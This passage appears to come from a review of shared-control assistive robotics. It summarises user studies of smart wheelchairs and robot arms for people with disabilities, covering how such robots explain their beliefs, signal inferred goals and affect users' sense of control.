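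Several people complained that the chair responded late. One pushed harder to correct its direction, and others said they had already corrected again by the time it reacted, which made it jerk. This could cause errors in software that treats frequent or forceful commands as a sign of what the driver wants, since some of these are only reactions to the delay.

### Results with wheelchair users and care-home residents

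Far fewer wheelchair users have taken part in these studies. Carlson and Demiris repeated their test with one, a woman with arthritis and a chronic pain condition who used a powered chair for longer trips. She had two minor crashes without help, one after turning too early out of a doorway and one after approaching a door too fast. The assistance prevented similar crashes by delaying the turn and slowing the chair. She liked being able to get close enough to a water cooler to pour herself a drink, but she felt the chair sometimes "overcompensated" when it predicted a collision. The problem with tabletops also came up in her trial.

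Mitchell and colleagues summarise a test of NOAH with six care-home residents aged 66 to 97. All had mild to moderate cognitive impairment, and none was allowed a powered chair. Each drove eight times through a maze of Styrofoam blocks, with and without the system. NOAH reduced frontal collisions for all six. Some collisions still happened because the camera had a narrow field of view. The soft blocks may also have made people less careful than real walls would.

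The residents were frustrated when the chair stopped. It blocked them earlier than necessary, and the only explanation they got was a spoken instruction. Those who were already good at avoiding collisions took longer with the system than without it. Residents who were more anxious or confused wanted more direct control, which the researchers had not expected.

The same team ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software, to find out what residents would prefer. A researcher with a second joystick intervened whenever an intelligent chair would have. Ten residents of three care homes in the Vancouver area took part, six women and four men aged 62 to 98, all with mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Three already drove powered chairs, and care staff had refused them to five others.

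Each resident drove 45 times, doing five tasks three times in each of three modes. The tasks included using a lift, docking at a table and backing into a parking space. The first mode was the slowing and stopping described earlier. In the second, the researcher steered the chair away from obstacles closer than about 30 cm. In the third, the chair drove itself unless the resident stopped it. After each task, residents ranked the modes, which gave 50 comparisons for each pair of modes.

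| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or stopping | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering or fully automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Fully automatic or stopping | 26 | 18 | 6 |

Residents significantly preferred steering to each of the other two modes (p < 0.05 for both), but their preference between automatic driving and stopping was not significant. Preferences also seemed to depend on the task, though no difference within a single task was significant. Automatic driving did best in the long hallway. At the table, residents tended to prefer stopping to automatic driving, and some waved their hands, shouted "stop!" or reached out to touch the table as the chair brought them in.

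These rankings show how people felt about assistance that almost never went wrong, because the hidden researcher could see every obstacle and knew the destination. Real software often lacks this information. Residents never drove without any assistance, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred that.

### What residents said about being stopped or steered

Some residents welcomed the help because they knew they missed things. One man with poor eyesight said that the chair had better depth perception than he did. A woman who disliked the jerky stops still valued them as a warning about things she hadn't seen: "it lets me know that I am doing something wrong".

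A driver can't learn from a stop alone where the obstacle is or which way is clear. One man said the stopping mode was "not really doing much to help", because he had to find a way around by trial and error and was afraid of steering into people coming the other way. Three residents wanted more information about where obstacles were and which way to steer. Being steered could be just as frustrating. The same man objected when the chair corrected him as he backed into a parking space, because he thought he could do it by himself. He felt more comfortable only after someone explained what the chair was doing.

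Others wanted the final say over where they went. One woman, who was often confused and admitted that her judgement was not always good, wanted the chair to go where she chose "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody. A man who received spoken directions that conflicted with his plans said he would sometimes like to go his own way. The researchers had given these residents a destination, so the study defined a driver who went elsewhere as off course, though in daily life he might have changed his mind.

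Two residents in the study drove at things for another reason, to see whether the chair would stop. One of them tried it with passing staff and seemed more confident in the steering mode afterwards. Software that treated these tests as evidence of poor eyesight or poor driving would be wrong about both people, and if it learned to restrict their driving as a result, they would lose control of the chair because of a sensible check.

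A few residents worried about the effects of constant help. One woman, who often fell asleep in automatic mode, thought that she might forget how to drive. The researchers noted that steering correction could also deprive people of practice. *Evaluation of the feasibility of an error-minimized approach*, by Smith, Miller and colleagues, instead examines shared control as a way to teach older adults with cognitive impairment by limiting their mistakes as they learn. One resident in the Wizard-of-Oz study wanted help in stages: "safety first, then train, then compensate". He said he would want to try driving himself in a new place before resorting to the automatic mode.

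## Robots that show and explain what they believe

When a wheelchair stops without explanation, or an arm doesn't offer to pick up a cup, the user has to guess what the robot has detected. Besch and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers its hand with a joystick, and when the hand gets near an object, the robot offers actions such as grasping, which it then completes under shared control. If the robot doesn't offer an action the user expected, the user can ask why, then accept the answer or contradict it. Contradicting the answer changes the robot's world model.

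The researchers call their method model reconciliation, a term from AI planning for explaining a decision by pointing out where the robot's model of the situation differs from the person's. Earlier methods often assumed that the robot knew everything the person believed, but stating all those beliefs would burden the user. This method instead uses a large language model to estimate the difference from a single question.

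### Five possible answers to "Why can't you?"

The robot draws on three records. An object database lists known kinds of object. The world model lists the particular objects the robot has located. An action model lists what the robot can do with them and the preconditions for each action, such as holding a bottle before pouring from it. The user's question may reveal that her beliefs differ from one or more of these records, or it may reveal no difference.

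| Kind of divergence | Example question | Robot's explanation | Can the user correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown object | Why can't you grasp the pineapple? | It does not know this kind of object | No, this usually needs an expert |
| Object not located | Why can't you grasp the purple mug? | It knows the mug but has not located one here | Yes |
| Unknown action | Why can't you cut the apple? | It has no training in cutting | No, this usually needs an expert |
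| Blocked action | Why can't you pour into the green mug? | It is not holding a container to pour from | Yes |
| False divergence | Why can't you grasp the apple? | It can grasp the apple | Yes, if the robot has missed an object |

The software looks for the cause in four steps. It first picks out the action and the object in the question and searches for the object in the database. If the object is there, the software checks whether the action is already available, and if so, it tells the user and stops. If the action is not available, it looks for the object in the world model. If it finds the object there too, it searches the list of blocked actions and reports the missing precondition. An action that is neither available nor blocked must be one the robot has not learned.

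### From the "greenish cup" to the grasp

In the researchers' main example, the user asks, "Why can you not grasp the greenish cup?" The language model matches "greenish cup" to the green mug in the database. The robot has no available grasp for a green mug, and its world model doesn't contain one, so it replies that it has not located a green mug. The user objects, "But there is a green mug on the counter!"

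In the recovery step that follows, a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, looks for the mug in the camera image. If it finds the mug, it suggests a way to move the wheelchair so that the robot's ordinary object detector gets a better view. If it doesn't, or if moving the chair doesn't help, the software adds the mug to the world model based on the user's claim that it is there. The user then drives the robot's hand towards the mug to show where it is.

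The researchers demonstrated this on the real robot but left out the suggestion to move the chair. After the user objected, the robot offered the grasp it had withheld and completed it under shared control. They repeated the demonstration with a thermos bottle.

A user may be surprised that a robot cannot find a mug she can see. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) describes how people wrongly assume that a robot's field of view is as wide as their own. It proposes four augmented-reality indicators of what the robot can see, so that people know its limits before they make a request. They might then ask for "the cup on the right" instead of "the cup". A more specific request could also expose the user's mistake. If the user in the kitchen asked for the mug on the left, a robot that compared her words with its world model would immediately detect the mismatch.

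### Forty test conversations

Besch and colleagues tested the language part of the system on a simulated copy of the robot. They wrote 40 episodes, each with a photograph, a matching world model, a question and sometimes a follow-up from the user. They ran each episode three times, for a total of 120 conversations.

| Unit tested | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot has not located an object | 13 | 100% |
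| Explaining a missing precondition | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggesting how to recover when the robot has not located an object | 16 | 78.1% |

Many of the errors about preconditions came from obscure names in the robot's records. The database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, "bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of such names, accuracy on that unit rose to 92.4%. They wrote the dictionary after examining the failures and tested it on the same 11 episodes, so accuracy on new questions may be lower.

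The recovery suggestions failed mainly because the model recommended the wrong wheelchair movement. Besch and colleagues used a fairly small model that ran on a workstation beside the robot, and they think its weak spatial reasoning may have caused these errors. In an early trial, the model also inferred from a green apple that a "greenish mug" was present.

The same model did considerably worse on all three units when it had the photograph and general information about the robot but none of the robot's own records. This makes sense, because a photograph of a mug on a counter cannot show that the robot failed to register the mug.

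The accuracy figures average the judgements of one of the researchers and the language model that produced the answers. The two agreed closely, but neither was independent of the system. Besch and colleagues did not run a user study, so there is no evidence yet on whether disabled people find the explanations helpful or notice errors in them.

### When the user's correction is wrong

The robot checks its records before it answers a question, but if the user contradicts it, it ultimately accepts what she says as true. This suits the cases the researchers had in mind, in which the robot's perception has failed and the user can see the object. If the user is mistaken, her correction adds an error to an accurate world model.

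Suppose a microwave is closed but looks open from where the user is sitting. She asks why the robot can't close it, and the robot explains that it is already closed. She says it is open, so the robot changes its record to match. It will now offer to close the closed door and will no longer offer to open it. Wrongly telling the robot that an object is present is less risky, because the user has to drive the hand towards the object and will probably notice if it isn't there. The recovery step has no such check for a door.

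The robot could instead treat her reply as evidence and weigh it against how sure it already was, which overwriting the record does not do. Suppose people are right about the door 90% of the time, whether it is open or closed. If the robot was 99% sure that the door was closed, her reply should raise the probability that it is open from 1% to about 8%. If the robot was 60% sure because of a poor camera view, the same reply should raise that probability from 40% to about 86%.

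Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a dialogue that does not assume that either the person or the robot has the correct model. Language models help the person and robot work out where their models differ. The researchers have proposed a user study but have not reported one.

Another gap in the German system is that none of its five categories covers a disagreement about where a known object is, such as the one between the robot and the user in the kitchen. If she asked why the robot couldn't grasp the mug, it would find the mug on the right in its world model and tell her that it could grasp it. That answer is true, but it doesn't tell her that she is reaching to the wrong side, and she would have to think of asking to get it.

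### Revealing the goal through motion

Other robots reveal their guess about the user's goal without being asked. The arm's motion gives some indication of the goal, but a poor one when two objects lie in nearly the same direction. Liu and colleagues therefore make the arm exaggerate its path towards the goal it has inferred. This reverses the HERB work, in which people learned to exaggerate their movements so that the robot could interpret them.

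Their software scores how clearly each possible movement points to the inferred goal:

legibility = ln P(movement | inferred goal) − ln P(movement | most likely other goal)

The probabilities come from the same user model that the robot uses to interpret joystick commands. The robot chooses the movement with the highest value of

λ × legibility − remaining distance to the inferred goal

where λ sets how much clarity matters compared with speed.

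Suppose a mug and a glass stand close together, and the robot has inferred that the user wants the mug. A step straight ahead is equally likely for either object, so its legibility is 0, and it would leave the hand 40 units from the mug. A step slightly to the outside is five times as likely for someone who wants the mug as for someone who wants the glass, so its legibility is ln 5, or about 1.6, but it would leave the hand 41 units away. With λ = 0 the robot goes straight, but with λ = 1 it takes the outside step, which scores −39.4, compared with −40 for the straight step.

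Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets close together. The researchers paused each attempt halfway and asked the participant whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| Measure | Ordinary assistance (λ = 0) | Medium legibility (λ = 5) | High legibility (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Identified the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
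| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With ordinary assistance, people were barely better than chance at telling which of the two targets the robot had inferred. Medium legibility was enough to fix this. Participants found the strongest setting more intuitive, but it was no better for collaboration, possibly because some found it too assertive.

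Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. When the arm moved legibly, they put 27% less effort into the joystick, but the average attempt took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Their ratings of the collaboration rose from 5.3 to 8.2 out of 10. The robot took over completely whenever they let go of the joystick, so people who could see that it had identified the right box could stop steering sooner.

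Liu and colleagues did not measure trust or test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. They warn that clear, assertive motion could make the robot's wrong guess harder for the user to ignore, though it might also help the user spot the error earlier.

### Showing or speaking the guess

A screen or a voice can reveal the robot's guess without lengthening the arm's path. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, keeping the assistance the same and changing only what it revealed. Their 25 participants, recruited on a university campus, used a Kinova arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a more cluttered table. Each person did both tasks under six conditions: a plain joystick, assistance that did not reveal its guess, and the same assistance with a simple display, a detailed display, simple speech or detailed speech.

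The simple display showed a camera picture on a tablet, with a box around the most likely object. The detailed display put a box, a name and a confidence score on every candidate. Simple speech named the most likely object each time the guess changed. Detailed speech also gave the confidence for each object above 40%.

All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time the robot's inferred goal matched the user's real one and reduced the number of times the robot changed its guess. Since the inference software was the same throughout, these gains must have come from how people steered once they knew what the robot had inferred. The four kinds did not differ significantly from each other, so showing the full probability distribution had no measurable benefit over showing only the top guess.

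Trust improved less consistently. In the sorting task, the simple display raised it from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7 (p = 0.033 after correction for multiple comparisons). None of the other kinds of feedback raised trust significantly there, and none did in the shelving task. The conditions people liked best also depended on the task:

| Condition | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|
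| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Simple speech | 12% | 16% |
| Detailed speech | 0% | 8% |
| Simple display | 24% | 48% |
| Detailed display | 52% | 16% |

People liked seeing the numbers when there were few objects but found them overwhelming on a crowded table. They trusted the robot more with visual feedback than with speech (p = 0.001). One person complained that detailed speech was "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Others liked short spoken updates because they could keep watching the arm.

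An earlier experiment found that showing the goal alone was not enough. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people wear an augmented-reality headset and grasp objects with a robot that assisted them to varying degrees. One group saw no graphics, another saw a sphere around the inferred goal, and a third saw the sphere and the robot hand's planned path.

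People who saw no graphics left the controls alone for 33% of the time, on average. This rose to 58% with the sphere and the path (p = 0.010), but the increase to 39% with the sphere alone was not significant. People rated the robot's predictability at 2.2 out of 5 with no graphics, 2.3 with the sphere and 3.2 with both.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Belsare and colleagues measured whether the robot had the right goal, and naming the goal helps a user correct it. Brooks and Szafir measured whether people would let go of the controls, and people may also need to know how the arm will reach the goal before they do that. Brooks and Szafir had only nine people in each group, so they could have missed a modest benefit from the sphere alone.

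### Asking for help by touch

A display is useful only while the user is looking at it. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues therefore combined a headset with a wristband that squeezes and vibrates, in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021). The headset shows a path to each likely goal in bright orange, which fades toward transparent for less probable goals. The wristband alerts the user when the robot reaches a point where the likely goals call for different movements.

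The robot moves by a simple form of hindsight optimization, so it takes a compromise path while it is unsure of the goal. To decide when to send an alert, it calculates how much worse its next movement would be than the best movement for each goal, then averages these losses, weighted by each goal's probability. If the average passes a threshold, the wristband vibrates in the pair of directions that should be most informative about the goal, such as left and right.

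Suppose the mug and the glass are equally likely and stand 10 cm to either side of the hand's path. The robot moves straight ahead in steps of 1 cm. The average loss, which the researchers measure using squared distances, is about 2.5 when the objects are 40 cm ahead and 8.3 when they are 10 cm ahead. With a threshold of 5, the robot would ask for help somewhere between those two distances.

Ten people used the system for four tasks, such as placing a cup on a shelf or steering around an obstacle, while playing a game on a screen that faced another way. They tried the headset alone, the wristband alone, both together, and a window on the game screen that showed the robot's goal probabilities and text alerts. With both devices, people spent less time on the joystick than in any other condition, and the robot learned more about their goal per second of steering (p < 0.01 for both). The headset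 alone did not significantly reduce joystick time. People scored higher in the game whenever they wore the wristband, presumably because they no longer had to keep checking the robot. They preferred the combination, though several found the headset uncomfortable. The study did not measure trust.

This partly makes up for hindsight optimization's failure to seek information, but the alerts depend on the robot being unsure. After the user in the kitchen pushes left twice, the robot gives the glass a probability of 0.97. If the objects are placed as in the last example and are 10 cm ahead, the average loss is only about 0.8, so the wristband would stay still while the arm went to the wrong object.

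### Why a goal guess can mislead

Everyone in these studies could see where the objects were, so a surprising signal could only mean that the robot had misread their goal. A user who is mistaken about where the objects are may misunderstand the signal or take it as confirmation. The table shows how the user in the kitchen, who doesn't know about the swap, would probably interpret each kind of signal.

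| Signal | If the robot has inferred the glass | If the robot has inferred the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated motion | The arm swings left, which seems right | The arm swings right, as if it had chosen the glass |
| A sphere at the goal | It appears on the left, which seems right | It appears on the right, as if around the glass |
| A spoken name | "Glass" sounds like a misread goal | "Mug" sounds right, but the arm pulls right |
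| A box on a camera picture | She can see a glass on the left | She can see the mug on the right |

The first two signals are most dangerous when the robot has inferred that she wants the glass, because they reinforce her mistake. She may let go of the joystick, confident that the robot has understood her, and it will finish the reach to the glass. If the robot has correctly inferred that she wants the mug, the same signals will look like errors to her, and she will probably push harder to the left.

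She at least learns from the spoken name that something is wrong. But if she hears "glass", she will probably keep pushing left, thinking the robot has misread her. Hearing "mug" while the arm pulls right is a better clue, though she still can't tell whether she or the robot is wrong about the mug's location.

The camera picture works best because it shows her the table, whichever object has the box. The detailed display would also help her, even if the robot gave the mug a probability of only 3%, because the label, rather than the probability, would show her where the mug really is. So the finding that the full distribution added no benefit may not apply to users who are mistaken about the scene.

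### Showing a driver what the chair has detected

A wheelchair can display facts about its surroundings without guessing a destination. Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, in *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, gave drivers a headset that drew the chair's predicted path on the floor and put a green circle wherever the path crossed an obstacle, which was where the software was likely to intervene. Two arrows showed the driver's joystick command and the corrected one, and a screen above the driver's line of sight showed the view behind the chair. The green circles show a driver obstacles she hasn't noticed, provided that the chair's laser scanners have detected them.

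Sixteen able-bodied people drove a course four times, some with graphics displayed in the headset and others with the headset blank. The group without graphics was faster on every run. Drivers rated the rear view 4.1 out of 5 but the path and the green circles 2.4. Many misunderstood the arrows and wondered whether they should match the corrected one.

The low rating for the circles may reflect the headset more than the idea. Its display covered only about 30 degrees horizontally and 17.5 degrees vertically, and some people rarely noticed anything on the floor. The other graphics also distracted them. Drivers with graphics faced the obstacle markers for a median of 33% of the time, while drivers without graphics faced the same places for 78%. A display meant to warn drivers of hazards on the floor could therefore draw their gaze away from those hazards.

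A later system added eye tracking to the headset. In *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, Zolotas and Demiris (2020) report that its explanations helped drivers recover faster from problems caused by a mismatch between what they expected and what the chair did.

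## How users judged the loss of control

A user may dislike it when the robot goes against her, even if she understands why. Several studies have asked people how much help they want or how much in control they feel, and better performance did not always lead to better ratings.

### Steering the arm or clicking on the object

In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues describe a three-week study of ten people with spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not pick up any of the test objects unaided. For one to two hours a week, participants used a robot arm beside their wheelchair to fetch six household objects from a high shelf and a low one. The researchers split them at random into two groups. The manual group steered the gripper's position and angle. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the robot reached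 for and grasped it.

At the end, everyone filled in a standard questionnaire about how an assistive device affects a person's life, with scores from −3 to 3.

| Average score | Manual group | Automatic group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Overall | 2.19 | 2.00 |

The automatic group worked faster and gave fewer commands, but was no more satisfied. In interviews, people said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge when they steered it themselves. The overall gap of 0.19 is small compared with the automatic group's standard deviation of 0.67, and self-esteem was slightly higher in that group. The results therefore suggest that automation failed to raise satisfaction, not that it lowered it. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), the journal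 article on the study, reaches much the same conclusion.

Each participant in this study used only one of the two modes, so none of them could say which they preferred. Later papers sometimes treat the study as a direct test of preference. For example, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* describes the participants as having compared the two modes.

Needing more clicks was strongly associated with lower satisfaction in the automatic group (r = −0.90), but only weakly in the manual group (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the robot's. That is plausible, but with so few people in each group, one or two unusual users could have produced the difference.

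### Handing over one decision at a time

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) compared smaller steps in autonomy. In a laboratory, a JACO arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. The participants always chose the fruit, and the robot always made the movements. That left three decisions: whether to spear the fruit straight down or at an angle, when to bring it to the mouth, and whether to hold the fork level or tilted for the bite.

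In the low-autonomy version, the person made all three decisions. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of them. The researchers also ran each of these three versions with a deliberate error, from which the robot recovered after one try.

Ratings did not differ significantly between levels of autonomy, either for these ten people or for eight others who watched videos of an actor being fed, perhaps partly because handing over a single decision didn't noticeably reduce the effort. On average, participants said they would accept errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth.

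Users' comments varied more than their ratings. One man wanted to give a single command and, except for the speed, let the robot "decide everything else". Another preferred the robot to act on its own until something went wrong, and then ask him how to proceed.

Jonnavittula and colleagues cite this study as evidence that disabled adults prefer shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control. The study can't support that claim, because no version let people steer the arm by hand and the ratings did not differ clearly between the versions it compared.

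### Asking an operator for more or less help

In the other study that Jonnavittula and colleagues cite for this claim, users chose the robot's share of control. For *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) recruited 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, to move a MICO arm into position for grasping or scooping. Participants first tried direct control and three preset levels of help. They then told an operator whether they wanted more or less help, tried the new setting, and repeated this until they were satisfied, which took ten minutes on average.

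The robot's share of the blended command depended on its confidence about the goal. The operator could adjust the confidence at which the robot started to help, the confidence at which its share stopped rising, and the largest share it could have. The share rose linearly between those two confidence levels.

For example, say the robot starts to help at a confidence of 0.3 and reaches its maximum share of control, 0.6, at a confidence of 0.7. At a confidence of 0.5, its share is half of 0.6, or 0.3. If the user asks for more help, the operator lowers both confidence thresholds by 0.1 and raises the maximum share by 0.1. At the same confidence, the robot's share is then 0.75 × 0.7, or about 0.53. The researchers changed several numbers at once so that users would notice the difference. If a user asked for more help and then immediately for less, the operator halved the step size.

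Each person chose a setting for each of two tasks, 34 in all. People were clearly slower with seven of these settings than with the strongest preset, and they changed control modes more often with 14. They had already tried the strongest preset, so some may have given up speed to keep more control, although the questionnaire did not cover their reasons.

On the second task, the injured participants increased the robot's help (p = 0.020), while the uninjured ones reduced it (p = 0.006) even though their performance got worse. With their chosen settings, the two groups no longer differed significantly in speed (p = 0.096). Gopinath and colleagues call the groups statistically equivalent, but a study with four injured people could easily have missed a real difference.

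### At a trade fair and at home

In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues asked a larger group of disabled people about automation in general. At a trade fair for rehabilitation and care in Düsseldorf, 24 wheelchair users moved boxes from a shelf to a basket with a JACO arm. The software suggested a direction of movement suited to the situation, and the user decided whether to follow it.

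Participants rated how much automation they would like on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (a fully autonomous robot). They most often answered 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. They wanted to stay independent of technical devices, but agreed that their physical limitations made some automation helpful or even essential. They had tried only one kind of assistance, so their answers reflect a general attitude more than a comparison. Participants also wanted the system to show which object it was targeting, and some wanted the option to steer manually when the suggestions didn't suit them.

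*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 39-year-old man with complete quadriplegia who used a wheeled robot with an arm in his home for 12 days. He controlled it through sleeves on his forearms that picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists. From the ninth day, the robot could line itself up with an object he named, and from the eleventh it could also help him drive it between rooms.

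The robot followed its planned route only while the user kept signalling it to move. If he signalled a turn opposite to the plan, the software followed only his turn, and if he signalled reverse, it ignored the plan. Fetching an energy drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds on the one unassisted attempt and an average of 517 seconds over two assisted attempts. On the last day, he rated the assisted version of a drinking task as more usable than the unassisted one, with a similar workload.

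The researchers measured usability and workload but not the user's sense of control. Because the software always let him steer off its route, we can't infer from the ratings how he would have felt about a robot that overrode his steering.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Satisfaction and usability are only indirect signs of whether people feel in control. Psychologists measure the sense of agency more directly, by asking people whether they felt they caused a movement or by having them estimate the delay between an action and its effect. When people cause the effect themselves, they tend to judge the delay as shorter than it was.

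Collier and colleagues used the first method with 24 participants, who steered a Kinova arm to a small can with a joystick. The researchers set the robot's share of control, α, to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants the value. Participants then rated four statements on a five-point scale, including one that the arm had moved "as if it was obeying my will" and one that they had caused the movement they saw.

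The joystick always set the arm's speed, so the robot influenced only its direction. With α at 1, the arm went straight to the can whichever way the person pushed, and the person could stop it early only by letting go of the joystick.

All four ratings fell as α rose. The differences between 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1 were not significant, so most of the loss occurred in the middle of the range. People felt more in control on attempts where the arm took a longer path (r = 0.52), but this doesn't mean that efficiency itself made them feel less in control, because a higher α both shortened the path and took control away. On some attempts with a high α, the path was nearly as short as possible and people still rated their agency above neutral. Collier and colleagues also cite experiments outside assistive robotics in which automation increased the sense of agency, so automation doesn't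 always reduce it.

Collier and colleagues explain the decline with the comparator model, a theory that people feel less in control when they notice an action's result differs from what they expected. A robot cannot ask for ratings several times a second, so they propose tracking the angle between the motion the user commands and the motion the arm makes. If the user pushes left while the robot steers straight ahead at the same speed, the angle is 18 degrees when α is 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75.

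In their data, larger angles tended to go with lower agency ratings, but they show this only in a graph, without a statistical test. They expect the angle to reflect people's immediate feeling of control more than their later judgement of it, but they compared the angle only with questionnaire answers, which measure the judgement.

Using the angle also assumes that people expect the arm to move exactly as they command. This is reasonable for someone who understands the controls, but it doesn't fit the lunar lander players, who felt that software that replaced their actions was carrying out their intentions. The angle can also be misleading for the user in the kitchen, who is wrong about the table there. In the data table, α is assumed to be high whenever she and the robot disagree.

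| Situation | She pushes | The arm moves | Angle | Where the arm is heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is mistaken, and the robot has inferred the glass | left | left | 0° | glass |
| She is mistaken, but the robot has inferred the mug | left | right | 180° | mug |
| She has seen her mistake, but the robot still infers the glass | right | left | 180° | glass |

The angle is smallest when the robot helps the user make her mistake. It is equally large when the robot corrects the mistake and when it stops her from correcting it herself. A robot that kept the angle small to protect her sense of agency would obey her in all three cases, but obeying her would be right only when she is correcting her own mistake.

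### A dial and a chart

Collier and colleagues then let the same people set α with a dial before or during a task. Each person tried eight times to grasp a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. In 54% of attempts the average α was at or near 0.5, in 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was 0.

The dial started at 0.5 each time, and in two-thirds of the attempts participants didn't turn it after the task began, so this may not reflect a preference for sharing control equally. The researchers suspect that using the dial while steering took too much mental effort. Some participants may also have been unsure what a small turn would do. In the earlier test, most didn't notice a difference of 0.1 in α, though they usually noticed 0.2.

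Users also can't tell what the robot will do from a number for its overall share of control. In *User-customizable Shared Control for Robot Teleoperation via Virtual Reality*, Luo, Zolotas and colleagues instead displayed five settings on a chart in a virtual-reality headset: speed, ease of turning, responsiveness, help with judging depth, and help with avoiding obstacles. Twelve able-bodied people used a robot arm to guide a loop along a bent wire, trying not to touch the wire. They did this five times in each of four sessions over two weeks, with a differently shaped wire in the last session.

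Four people had no assistance. Another four had assistance, and the software adjusted its settings after each attempt based on how far the person had strayed from the wire. These four could see the chart but not change it. The last four could edit the settings between attempts.

| Last session, with the new wire | No assistance | Automatic settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 28.5 s | 43.2 s | 25.5 s |
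| Average collisions | 1.70 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
| Own skill, out of 10 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Own success, out of 10 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

Over the later sessions, people who chose their own settings were significantly faster than those with automatic settings (p < 0.001), but not than those without assistance (p = 0.81). Ratings of skill, success and difficulty did not differ significantly between the groups. Each group had four people, so the study could have detected only very large differences in opinion. None of the questions covered the sense of control. The automatic settings also came from one particular method, which used only the distance to the wire and gave everyone similar settings.

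### Why the answers differ

Errors by the robot explain some of the variation. People in the HERB study stopped trusting the aggressive mode after they saw it fail, and users of the automatic mode in Kim and colleagues' study were less satisfied when they needed more clicks. The deliberate errors in the feeding study had weaker effects, perhaps because the robot always recovered on the next try. Some people also adapt to errors. When the robot in the home study mistook a cup for its lid, the task took over a minute longer than without assistance, and the user learned to describe objects more precisely.

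In the earlier experiments on grasping and feeding with a robot arm, people also accepted a greater loss of control when the robot took over work they found hard. The studies in this section add little to that finding, because Kim and colleagues measured satisfaction only once, after people had used both shelves, and the dial results combine the bottle with the golf ball.

The same task can be far harder for someone with a more severe impairment. One participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, who already used a Kinova arm without autonomy, said that bringing one piece of fruit to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes. The average trial in the study took a minute and a half. People with more severe limitations also gave higher scores on the questions about autonomy (p < 0.03).

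Those higher scores are weaker evidence for a link with impairment than they seem. The same people also rated the robot as more useful in general, and they did not favour the more autonomous versions significantly more than the other participants did, so they may simply have liked the robot more. The injured participants who asked Gopinath and colleagues' operator for more help are better evidence, because they chose the level of help themselves, but there were only four of them.

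Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder limitations are harder to please because they expect more of a robot. They did not measure expectations, so this is a guess. Expectations from earlier experience seemed to matter at the trade fair, where people used to driving an arm with an ordinary joystick struggled to apply their skills to the suggested movements.

Practice may help explain why Kim and colleagues' automatic group was not more satisfied than the manual group. The manual group improved over the three weeks until the two groups took about the same time, although the automatic group still put in less effort. The man in the home study also got faster without assistance, by about 33 seconds a day on the drinking task. Users who are still improving may have less reason to hand over control, and may enjoy getting better at the task.

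There is little evidence about how users judge the timing of help. In one of the feeding trials, the robot deliberately waited five seconds after the person opened their mouth, and nobody perceived the delay as an error. This is weak evidence about how users would judge a robot that takes over in the middle of a reach, because the participants were waiting for a bite and not steering.

### What the ratings show about mistaken commands

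None of these studies gave people a false belief about the world, overrode the resulting commands, and then asked how they felt once they knew the truth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues explicitly treat users as experts whose choices should generally work, and say that their study does not cover users who choose badly.

The agency study comes closest to testing an override, because with α at 1 the robot ignored the direction of every push. It always headed for the can, which was where the person wanted to go. People still felt less in control, so being right about the goal isn't enough to keep users feeling in charge. But their commands were at worst imprecise, so the ratings measure how people feel when a robot straightens their path to an object they can see, not when it turns them away from a place where they wrongly think the object is.

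A few participants held false beliefs by accident. Several of Kim and colleagues' manual users confused swinging the gripper sideways with twisting it, so they took longer and gave more commands. One of Luo and colleagues' participants misunderstood a setting on the chart and performed worse after changing it. These mistakes were about the controls, not about where things were, and neither paper reports how the participants felt when they found out.

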